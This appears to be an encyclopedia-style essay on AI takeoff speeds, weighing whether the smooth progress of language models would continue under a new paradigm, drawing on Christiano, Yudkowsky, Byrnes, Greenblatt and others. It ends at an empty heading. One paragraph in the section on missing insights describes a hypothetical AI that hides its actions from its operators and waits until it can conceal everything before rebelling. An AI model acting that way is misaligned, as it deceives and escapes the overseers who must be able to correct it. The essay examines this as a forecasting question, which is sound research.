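# Whether smooth AI progress in the language-model era would survive a change of paradigm

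## What "smooth progress", "paradigm" and "fast takeoff" mean

In AI research, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether a takeoff would be gradual or abrupt. During a gradual takeoff, people could test weaker systems, learn from their failures and persuade governments to act, but they would have to finish most of that work before an abrupt one.

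Progress is *smooth*, or continuous, when each new result lies near the extrapolation of earlier ones. One of the best-known series of measurements since OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) covers 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and tracks their *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR timed professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. The time horizon doubled about every seven months, and each new result lay close to the earlier trend.

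Some researchers take this record as evidence against a sudden leap to far more powerful AI. They say that even if language models stop improving, the next method will probably start about where the old one stopped and improve at a similar rate. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this view in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026).

Others reply that progress has been steady under one method, training ever larger language models, and that this is little evidence of what will happen when the method changes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects such a change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a new kind of learning algorithm would make today's curves of performance against computation irrelevant.

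### How developers make language models

Developers make a modern language model in stages, beginning with *pretraining*. A neural network (a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage of text. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable, and this repeats over an enormous quantity of text. *Scaled pretraining* means doing this with ever larger networks, more data and more computation.

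In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high score more likely. Nobody has to supply a correct example to imitate. Around 2022 developers used human ratings as the scores, which helped turn pretrained models into chatbots. By 2024 they were also rewarding models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

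That produced the *reasoning model*, a pretrained language model further trained with RL to work through problems step by step before answering. Such a model can use more computation on a harder question. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the new models were much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but they could not immediately apply that skill to booking a flight or organising an event.

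### How deep a change of paradigm goes

A *paradigm* is the basic way developers build and train AI systems. A paradigm shift replaces it or adds a new main source of capability. This definition covers changes of very different sizes, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different sizes in mind.

Alexander treats the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) from about 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from 2017. Chatbots trained on human feedback followed in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. We can then ask how far back any future system's branch splits from that of current language models.

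The shallowest change is a new training stage. To build reasoning models, for example, developers kept the transformer and its pretraining and added more RL.

A new architecture is a deeper change, because it alters how the parts of the network connect. The transformer did this in 2017, though developers kept training networks by gradient descent on large datasets. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who is sceptical of language models, expects a change about this deep or deeper. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may come from deep learning, but not from language models.

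The deepest of the three is a new learning algorithm, a different rule for how a system changes itself in response to experience. This is what Byrnes has in mind. He takes the human cortex as proof that such an algorithm exists, since people can found companies and invent sciences without anyone redesigning their brains for the job. He guesses that a system of this kind could reach human level after training on about one consumer graphics card, and that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate its first impressive results from superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything.

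Evidence from a shallow change may not apply to a deeper one. Adding a training stage leaves the network design, the pretraining and the data centres in place, so a trend that survives it is weaker evidence about an algorithm that would need none of them. Even a change of architecture can alter a trend. Byrnes points to a 2020 study in which the line relating computation to skill at predicting text was visibly different for transformers than for an older design, the LSTM.

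### A jump, a change of slope, and speed

People use "sudden" for at least three things.

A *level jump*, or discontinuity, is a single advance far above the trend. For example, the best system might be limited to one-hour tasks one month, and the next month a new system might do tasks that were several years away on the old trend. Progress may well return to its old rate afterwards.

A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress without a jump in level. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months and began doubling every three and a half, no single model might surprise anyone. But after a year at the new rate, AI would be a year ahead of the old trend, and the gap would keep widening.

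Fast progress requires neither. If the trend is steep enough, AI can go from modestly useful to far beyond human ability in a short time without departing from it. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, which describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, Alexander compares this with the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to well beyond human ability within another year.

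A smooth record is direct evidence about whether AI capabilities jump suddenly. It is weaker evidence about whether the rate of progress will change, and someone who worries only about fast progress can accept all the data and still be worried.

### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts, which looked for jumps in the history of technology, measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a steady (linear) trend the rule is:

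size of jump = (new level − old level) ÷ yearly progress − years elapsed

Because the rule subtracts the time elapsed, late progress does not count as a jump. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts called jumps of more than ten years moderate or substantial, and jumps of more than a hundred years large. To tell a jump from a faster mode of growth, the researchers kept the old trend after one surprising point, but after two in a row they generally accepted that the rate had changed and began a new trend at the third.

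These thresholds suit ships and cotton gins. They are very coarse for AI, where trends double within months. For a trend that doubles at a fixed interval, the calculation counts doublings:

size of jump = doubling time × log₂(new level ÷ old level) − time elapsed

If a model has a time horizon of one hour and its successor, seven months later, has a horizon of 16 hours, the successor is well above the two hours that the trend predicted. Sixteenfold growth is four doublings, which would take 28 months on trend, so the jump is 21 months. Anyone using the two models would notice an enormous difference, yet the jump is less than a fifth of AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten years. To reach that threshold, the successor would need a horizon of roughly 290,000 hours, or about 145 years of full-time work. METR could not measure a horizon that long. In May 2026 it added a notice to *Task-Completion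 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

So finding that AI has had no ten-year jump would rule out very little. A threshold of one or two years is more informative, but it makes noise easier to mistake for a jump.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. A doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on METR's revised estimates, puts the more recent rate at ten times a year. The same leap from one hour to 16 hours in seven months is a 21-month jump measured against the slower trend, but a jump of about seven months measured against the faster one. An analyst who keeps updating the trend will therefore find fewer jumps than one who keeps the old trend, and some of the jumps the second analyst finds will be a change in slope.

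Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what is measured. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists cotton cleaned per minute in a laboratory, cotton cleaned per worker per day, cost, injuries and the value of cotton, among other measures. A machine could transform the first of these while barely changing the last. The same problem arises with language models. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) records an exchange about perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Matthew Barnett observed that the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that no one could have told from the score at what value a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Both were right, because progress can be smooth on one measure while something people care about more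 jumps.

### Christiano's test of takeoff speed

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by the growth of the whole economy instead of by any one benchmark. In 2018 he defined a *slow* takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. In a *fast* takeoff, output doubles within one year without having first doubled within four. World output now grows just under 3% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

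The test is meant to measure how much weaker AI changes the world before the most powerful AI arrives. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about this earlier period. He pictured powerful AI emerging in a world that weaker systems had already transformed. His opponents, as he understood them, pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. "Slow takeoff" is a slightly odd label for Christiano's picture, since AI has large effects earlier in it. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

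Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known defender of an abrupt takeoff, objected to measuring takeoff by world output. In his comments in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expected output to stay on trend, growing at perhaps 5% a year, until everyone suddenly died, with no stage of 30% growth in between. Regulators and bureaucracies hold back the use of new technology, so even very capable AI might add little to output for years. An AI that could build its own advanced technology would not need anyone's permission. Steady growth in output would therefore fit Yudkowsky's forecast until the last moment, which makes the matter hard to settle by observation.

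The test has another weakness, which does not depend on catastrophe. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test, because a small sector can grow quickly for a long time before it shows up in the total. Suppose that AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows at a constant rate, with no level jump or slope change, while the rest grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, total output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, total output rises by only about a quarter in those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

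### A short history of the debate

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in 2008. According to Alexander, Hanson expected a transition over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one that took between a few hours and a few years. Christiano took up the gradualist side in 2018 in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky responded to it passage by passage in September 2021, and the two then debated in an online chat, where they struggled to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. After the debate, forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points less than before. As language models improved, the debate shifted to whether they were the right thing to extrapolate from. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more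 than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance saw language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He disagreed with that view, and he still expected the next generation of AI to be different in kind in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, which was recorded after a newer coding system's capabilities had surprised the interviewer.

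## The case that progress stays smooth when methods change

Christiano published his case for gradual progress in 2018, the year before GPT-2. He based it on how people develop technology when a lot of money is at stake, so it doesn't depend on language models. If he is right, the smooth progress since 2019 is one instance of a general pattern, and progress should stay smooth under the next method, however differently that method works.

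### A slightly worse version comes first

A slightly worse version of almost anything people want to build is easier to build. If many people are trying, and the slightly worse version is worth nearly as much, somebody will make it first. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss a financial version of this argument. Suppose a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would transform the world but not take it over, and then collected six months of enormous profits, so it would be strange if nobody had tried.

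Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have a precursor, but he denies that the precursor must have a comparable effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago had the first nuclear reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost could. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average. At 0.999, one fission leads to about a thousand in total before the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 the reaction keeps growing and is about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 rounds. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold.

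Yudkowsky's other main example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the same brain design but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, and a trait that is not under selection can change abruptly while selected traits change gradually. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so they would exploit a weak form of general intelligence as soon as they could build one. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human case, but it does not explain away Yudkowsky's underlying point that a modest change to a brain produced a very wide gain in ability.

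The disagreement narrowed a week later, when Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours. Christiano guessed that the time required would fall steadily, perhaps halving every year. At that rate about 13 years would separate the two systems, and the slower one would reach superintelligence long before anyone built the faster one. Yudkowsky thought that less than two years might separate them. Christiano therefore has to explain why the steps between versions are small, as well as why a slightly worse version comes first. His explanation for the small steps is investment.

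### How investment removes large jumps

When few people work on a problem, easy improvements can go unmade for years, and a newcomer with money or a good idea can make many of them at once. As more people join, they make each easy improvement soon after it becomes possible. The remaining improvements are small and take work, and there are enough of them that good and bad luck average out.

In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By 2025 they had cut the training time by a factor of 15, using 21 separate innovations in almost every part of the system, with an average gain of about 14% each. Progress of this kind requires only many independent sources of improvement, none of them very large, so a new design can be more than a small variation on the last one.

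Christiano expects jumps mainly in areas where few people work, and he thinks few people work there because the results are not very important. He attributes the jump made by the Go program AlphaGo to a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where many people worked, he saw "a long slog". An individual project in any field may still leap ahead when its programmers learn a standard trick, but the best system in a crowded field is unlikely to, because its builders already know the tricks.

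Later in his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said it is an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as semiconductors and machine learning that a small idea rarely has a big impact without a lot of further work. Even Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, though he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases.

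Large investment has to come before the powerful system. In 2021 Christiano estimated very roughly that the world spent $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion a year on computer hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions by the time AI began to transform the world. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

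Yudkowsky doubted that investors are so far-sighted. At the time, share prices were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company that he had been reading about for weeks. He asked why investment in AI, with fewer players and higher barriers to entry, should come early and smoothly if even heavily traded markets react late. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5% since the Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. The comparison is loose in any case, because prices can fall as fast as people change their minds, while better technology takes time to build.

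Start-ups are a more serious problem for Christiano. Small companies have often beaten rich incumbents, and Yudkowsky thought the software industry between 1980 and 2000 was enough to refute Christiano's view. One reply is to count the failures as well. If start-ups as a group returned 100% a year while the rest of the economy returned 5%, investors would be missing something obvious. If start-ups return 10%, the famous winners are the lucky results of many risky bets.

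The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that even if this argument shows that expected progress is smooth when averaged over all the bets, actual progress can still jump when one bet pays off. Christiano replied that such surprises account for a small share of technological progress. For algorithms, he guessed that about a tenth of the gains on problems people care about come from big jumps. He may well be right, but that tenth could include the gain that matters most.

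### From innovation to industry

Yudkowsky suggested that he was picturing an *innovation*, a single device or idea that does something new, while Christiano was picturing an *industry*, in which many organisations improve many parts of a product and overall performance rises gradually. Christiano agreed and added that innovations start small and have become industries by the time they are big enough to affect the world. He thought deep learning was already well along this path in 2021, since a typical new idea improved performance about as much as a modest increase in model size.

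Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs seek out industries that have them. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at all the examples they could find, and he asked for an example of a technology, other than nuclear weapons, that had arrived as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected AI to.

Yudkowsky offered the example of the Wright Flyer, the first successful powered aeroplane. It could do something no earlier machine could, but it was nearly useless. Engineers had to make aeroplanes much better before they mattered, and flying became an industry during that work. The example supports Christiano if what matters is the effect on the world, but it supports Yudkowsky if the first working version of an AI could improve itself, because it would not have to wait for engineers as the Flyer did.

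The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano's view, and he placed it further towards the innovation end than almost anything else. Even so, he noted, it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought it would have taken a few more years, and tens of billions more, for the bomb to significantly improve destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky had already remarked that, with the right choice of measure, someone could surely make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano also put the bomb project at only a couple of per cent of total munitions spending, which helps the other side because it means a small part of a large industry was enough to produce the exception.

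Cotra then summarized Christiano's position, and he more or less accepted her summary. In it, large algorithmic innovations arrive early, while the product is still poor. People then spend a long time scaling the product up and making routine improvements, until it becomes usable and eventually very good. She compared this with a view of evolution in which the major changes in brain design appeared in small birds and primates, and the later changes leading to humans were mostly more of the same. Christiano said the important part of "routine" was that the improvements are roughly predictable, and become more predictable as more people work on them and as they work on them longer.

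On this account, a large innovation does not cause a large jump because it comes at the bottom of the curve. Nobody has settled whether this is also true of an innovation that comes late, when huge data centres and thousands of engineers are already available to apply it.

### Which field has to be crowded?

Kosoy's main objection was that the prediction depends on how one defines the "field". When the Wright brothers started, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but quite a lot were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. A defender of the theory could therefore say afterwards that the jump had come in an uncrowded field. If some unknown "Technology X" suddenly overtook language models, the defender could likewise say that few people had been working on Technology X, even though many had been working on AI.

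Progress is smoother in a broad field than in a narrow one because jumps in different parts of the broad field partly cancel, but this works only if no single part can dominate the total. Kosoy thought the impact of inventions is so uneven that much of the jumpiness would remain after averaging.

She also questioned whether crowds make progress smooth, since the causation may run the other way. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements may attract a crowd, while one that offers a few large and difficult ones attracts a handful of specialists. If so, the crowd working on AI is evidence of the kind of improvement available now, but not much evidence about whether a large one remains to be found.

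Christiano came closest to defining the boundary in November 2021, in an exchange about EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, it needed about a quarter as much play as its predecessor. Yudkowsky thought this might contradict Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning these games from so little play, so a fourfold gain in a year was not very surprising. He then ranked some areas of AI by how crowded they were, with EfficientZero at the bottom, language models as of 2016 above it, and language models and computer vision as of 2021 near the top. He predicted that any method close to transforming the world would be far more crowded than all of these, and agreed that his view depended on something like this assumption.

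So for progress to stay smooth, many people must already be working on the new method itself, and money spent on language models does not automatically count. Some of that spending would carry over, because a new method could use the same chips, data centres and software tools, and many of the same engineers. But the easy gains specific to the new method would still be left to find. Yudkowsky had described this danger two months earlier, with a company investing a billion dollars in some unusual area of AI before anyone else had invested a hundred million.

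Christiano replied that a new method would not stay neglected, because it could attract money without being the best at anything. He thought a great many people would be extremely excited if it came within a factor of four of the best method's efficiency on tasks people care about. This is plausible for a method that shows its promise early, but one that looks hopeless until shortly before it works could still disrupt smooth progress.

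### New methods usually start out worse

Christiano expects any successor to deep learning to start out worse than deep learning, improve faster, and eventually overtake it, as new methods normally do. Anyone who follows both methods can anticipate the change. The car replaced the horse this way. An investor who studied only horses would have been surprised, but people built plenty of bad cars before they built good ones.

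If both methods improve by doubling at fixed intervals, the time this takes is:

time to catch up = log₂(old level ÷ new level) ÷ (1 ÷ new doubling time − 1 ÷ old doubling time)

Suppose the old method's performance doubles every seven months, while a new method starts at an eighth of that level and doubles every three and a half months. The new method catches up after 21 months. Because the two are level at that point, a graph of the best available system shows no jump, but it becomes steeper because the best system now improves twice as fast as before.

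A completely new lineage can look like a continuation of the old one. Buyers switch to a new product when it becomes slightly better than what they have, and most people first notice it then. A graph of the best system shows little of the years when the new product was worse. A smooth graph is therefore poor evidence that the underlying methods changed gradually or that people saw the change coming. It is still decent evidence that performance didn't jump suddenly, because a method that started far above the old one would show up clearly.

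Secrecy is one of two ways the graph could break. If the developers in the example hide the new method and release it seven months after the crossing, it will have doubled twice in that time while the old one doubled once, and the public will see a jump equal to seven months of progress at the old rate. Christiano accepts that this can happen, and gives 20 person-years of private work as an example of the effort that can make a method seem to come from nowhere. He thinks such surprises become smaller relative to the field as the field grows. Byrnes, however, thinks 20 person-years could be most of the work needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence.

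The other is a sudden shift of money. While a new method is worse than the old one, it attracts less investment, which leaves more easy gains to be made later. When everyone switches at once, the method may improve much faster than before, so an extrapolation from its early years would predict that it overtakes the old one later than it actually does. Christiano answers that in important fields, people start to invest heavily well before that point.

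### Why Greenblatt expects continuity without relying on language models

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar case in a 2025 reply to Byrnes. He expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, and he says this does not depend much on language models reaching human level. He gives three reasons.

The first is observations of language models and machine learning in general. These matter partly because something close to today's method may be enough. But Greenblatt also thinks that the rate at which language models improved is evidence about the rates to expect from other methods. This reasoning is easier to accept for causes that any method would share, such as growth in computing power and the number of researchers, than for features of the method itself. One respondent objected that language models do best on tasks that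 need little long-term context, whereas people keep learning as they work, so their chance of solving a hard problem can keep rising for days. A method that learned in that way might improve at a quite different rate, which the respondent expected to be somewhat faster.

His second reason is that computation will probably be a key driver of progress, and that developers will first reach any ability by using a lot of it. If so, the first system of a new kind will be expensive to train or run, and researchers will make it cheaper over the following months and years. That would spread out the impact, even if the ability were new.

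The third is the general pattern Christiano describes, in which people get a bad version of a technology before a good one. Of the three, only part of the first assumes anything about whether language models will need to be replaced by another method.

In a longer reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt doubts that the core of intelligence would be quick to find or perfect, even if it is fairly simple, as Byrnes suggests. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, yet developing one took many years of research. He adds that developers might be able to combine a new method with language models. If so, they could attach a weak version of it to an already strong system, and its early improvements would show up as ordinary gains, making the change smoother.

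### Why a successor might start where language models stop

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from the incentives of the leading AI companies. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that a company will not risk an unproven paradigm while more computation still improves language models. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies test the ideas they already have, after which scaling will continue from where it left off. In his view, earlier paradigm changes also let developers keep scaling after the old method had stopped using extra computation efficiently.

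This addition helps explain why the change of method might leave no gap in progress, but it does less to explain why there would be no jump upwards. A company whose models have stalled wants the best replacement it can find, even if that is far better than the old models. We can expect the replacement to start at about the old level only if we accept Christiano's claim that new methods are poor at first. We can expect it to improve at a similar rate only if we also assume that it turns extra computation into ability about as well as language models did before they stalled.

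The two arguments are also less compatible than they seem. Christiano's depends on rival methods attracting plenty of money before they overtake the old one, so that researchers use up the easy gains in advance. Alexander assumes that these methods already exist and that companies will take them up only when they need them. If so, few people will have worked on them beforehand, and spending on the chosen one will rise enormously within months. Christiano himself expects jumps under these conditions.

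Plentiful computation makes a sudden jump after a change of paradigm more likely. Alexander points out that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have done so, he argues, a change of paradigm need not delay powerful AI, because any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. But those five years were also the long period of refinement in Cotra's summary, when a new idea was still producing poor products and people had time to get used to it. Greenblatt still thinks a large jump is unlikely, but agrees that more available computation makes one more plausible.

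## The case that smoothness belongs to scaled pretraining

Christiano treats language models as one example of how important technologies improve. His critics think language models could be an exception, because progress since GPT-2 has been smooth due to the way these models learn, and progress with a different learning method could be different.

### Why pretraining might be unusually smooth

Yudkowsky made this argument in 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. He saw gradient descent as a way to memorise huge numbers of shallow patterns, far faster than evolution can store anything in genes. Text covers almost every subject, so a model that learns more of these patterns gets a little better at nearly everything. He thought such a model could handle a wide range of tasks while being less intelligent than a chimpanzee.

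Yudkowsky therefore accepted that systems like this might be broadly but only partly useful for a while before AI reached human level, provided the whole system was a stack of transformers. He said in Yudkowsky and Christiano that "matters are different if we're talking about Mu Zero instead of GPT-3."

MuZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned Go, chess and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. It builds a model of how a game responds to each move, then uses it to search through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Yudkowsky did not explain why this should make progress less smooth, but there are two plausible reasons. First, one part of MuZero can be nearly worthless until another part is good enough. Searching twenty moves ahead is little use if the model of the game goes wrong after three. GPT-3's answers come straight out of a single network,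 so a slightly better network gives slightly better answers. Second, MuZero produces its own training data by playing, so it learns from better games as it improves, whereas GPT-3's training text stayed the same however good the model became.

If this is right, adding reinforcement learning to a language model makes it somewhat less like GPT-3 and more like MuZero, so smooth progress before that change is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards.

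### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI comes first can be read as saying that if a powerful system needs twenty important ideas, someone will first build one that uses nineteen of them and is about 95% as good. Yudkowsky thinks this does not follow. He could find no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled 10% as many transactions, and no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value.

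Smooth gains in ability may have abrupt effects. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it is doing. It will probably get caught, so it has a reason to behave well and wait. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason. A small gain in ability then completely changes its behaviour, and the operators see no smaller rebellion beforehand to warn them.

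Christiano replied that he had no strong view about ingredients. His prediction is about what systems can do. He expects that whatever the most dangerous system does, earlier systems will have done practically the same thing, only more slowly or less well. A missing twentieth idea is a problem for him only if adding it makes the best system suddenly much better. Bitcoin is a doubtful example because it started with almost no users and took years to become important. The example about hiding is harder for him to answer, since it applies even if every measured ability improves smoothly.

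### How much one change of architecture can do

Yudkowsky also thought a single change of architecture could have a large effect. He expected that enlarging GPT-3 would never give it the deep generality he thought it lacked, and that something like a GPT-6 would contain at least one major architectural difference. Christiano did not think GPT-3 was missing a core of generality. He expected more layers, and maybe a different training objective, to be enough (Christiano and colleagues).

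Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a prediction by having Christiano name possible changes and Yudkowsky say whether each was large. Yudkowsky counted layers that solve an optimisation problem internally as large. He also counted carrying results over from one stretch of text to the next, though an existing model already did this without much effect. He did not count adding shared weights across that model's layers. He considered a new way of looking up earlier text borderline, but large if it let the model use 100 times as much text at once. Christiano remarked that by these standards researchers were already making large changes more than once a year. Yudkowsky answered that large changes are easy to find and usually bring small improvements, while large changes that work very well are much rarer.

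The size of a change in design is a poor guide to the size of the gain. Christiano suggested judging new ideas by how they affect the relation between computation and performance. They might leave it unchanged, save a factor of 10 or 100 in computation, or produce models that are radically better or gain much more from scale. By this test, the transformer looks like a modest improvement. Christiano thought that the older LSTM design, with continuing small fixes, would need only about three times as much computation to predict text equally well. He also cited a measurement from image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed level of performance was halving in a bit over a year. At that rate, a threefold gain is worth roughly two years of ordinary progress.

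Yudkowsky was sceptical of the threefold figure, and it is hard to check because researchers have little reason to carefully tune an LSTM that would still be worse than a transformer. The comparison also covers only a task that both designs could already do. Yudkowsky said his view allowed for a dangerous new method that made no big jump on existing tasks but scaled much faster on tasks few people were working on. He later added that an idea can barely change a graph when it arrives and still be necessary for what comes after. His example was an early technique for training deep networks, which he thought had set researchers looking for what makes a network trainable. Christiano doubted that the technique had been so important.

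Reasoning models, which appeared three years after this exchange, fit both forecasts. Developers kept the transformer and changed what they trained it to do, which Christiano had allowed for. But his list of changes included having the model take random internal actions and training them with reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky had said sounded like a large change. Reasoning models learn to think before answering in a fairly similar way.

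### Moravec's graph

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human-like mind would need a computer capable of ten trillion operations a second. By extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec was right about the price graph but failed when he tried to derive anything else from it. Computers kept getting cheaper, but nobody knew what program to run on them. Yudkowsky regards such graphs as surface phenomena that stay smooth until something they leave out intervenes.

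The Moravec example supports Yudkowsky less than he thought. Christiano pointed out (Christiano and colleagues) that in the same book Moravec put human-level AI about forty years away, around 2028, which made him one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. Yudkowsky remembered the date for supercomputers as the real forecast, while Christiano thought Moravec had meant the later date, for cheap personal computers. Christiano admitted there was no obvious reason why AI should have to wait for those, so Moravec may have been right partly by luck. He still thinks extrapolating trends has worked extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting.

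A narrower version of Yudkowsky's point holds. A trend in AI performance combines growth in spending, better chips, better algorithms and the supply of training data. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that these will continue roughly as before, or that gains in one will offset losses in another. If much of the progress came from imitating human text, the trend is poor evidence about how fast a system would improve by learning in some other way.

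### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that general ability can increase abruptly is that it did so once, in human evolution. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses that history as evidence about how much extra ability a given improvement to a mind brings. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in, so that historical evidence could refute it.

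He starts from the fact that evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. None of these genes was selected for nuclear physics, but brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to build a reactor. So a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must be able to produce ability in many fields at once, including fields that played no part in its development. An AI developer could also come across such an addition and, unlike evolution, could then make the mind 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips.

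In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's answer, that evolution was not selecting apes for usefulness, into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting all along for the ability to accumulate culture. The second is that developers will continually select for whatever makes their systems more capable. One commenter thought there probably were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but that evolution didn't select for them because culture brought little immediate advantage. AI would repeat this pattern only if developers overlooked a simple change that made their product far more useful.

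Investors might overlook a new paradigm if it did not look useful at first. Yudkowsky illustrates this with speed. As late as 1,000 years ago, cheetahs and falcons were much faster than people. An investor who cared only about speed would have funded better muscles and tendons and ignored the slow apes whose descendants would build cars and aeroplanes. General intelligence does not increase speed until there is a great deal of it. Christiano found the comparison confusing, and said the relevant question was whether early AI helps with the work people are already doing. The evidence so far favours Christiano, because general-purpose language models attracted huge investment while they were still worse than people at most jobs. But a different kind of generality might be less useful in its early stages.

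Christiano also doubts that the step from ape to human was so special. He guesses that it came mostly from bigger brains with more neurons. He extrapolated the relationship between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimpanzee-sized brain, which predicted a gap of about four standard deviations, or an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky objected that most people with an IQ of 40 may have damaged brains rather than just small ones. He also asked why size had not worked for elephants, whose brains are three or four times as heavy as ours, or for large dinosaurs, which could have supported bigger brains with a smaller share of their resources.

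Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples showed that brain design improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not that it did so after the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that this part of his case was weaker, though he still expected that the brain's design had changed in many ways as it grew. An early improvement, in small primates and birds, would fit Christiano's pattern of big ideas arriving while the product is still poor. Yudkowsky said that if enlarging the same brain had brought predictably more ability, intelligence would be less dangerous than he thinks it is.

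The researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap in capability had causes specific to evolution. Genes pass on almost nothing that an animal learns during its life, so each generation had to start nearly from scratch until humans had enough culture to hand their knowledge down. AI training has no such bottleneck, because gradient descent stores what the system learns directly in the network. This is a good reason not to expect a similar leap during pretraining. The argument is less reassuring about a new method that lets every copy of an AI keep learning as it works and share the results with the other copies, since that could do for AI roughly what culture did for humans.

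### A system that does not imitate people

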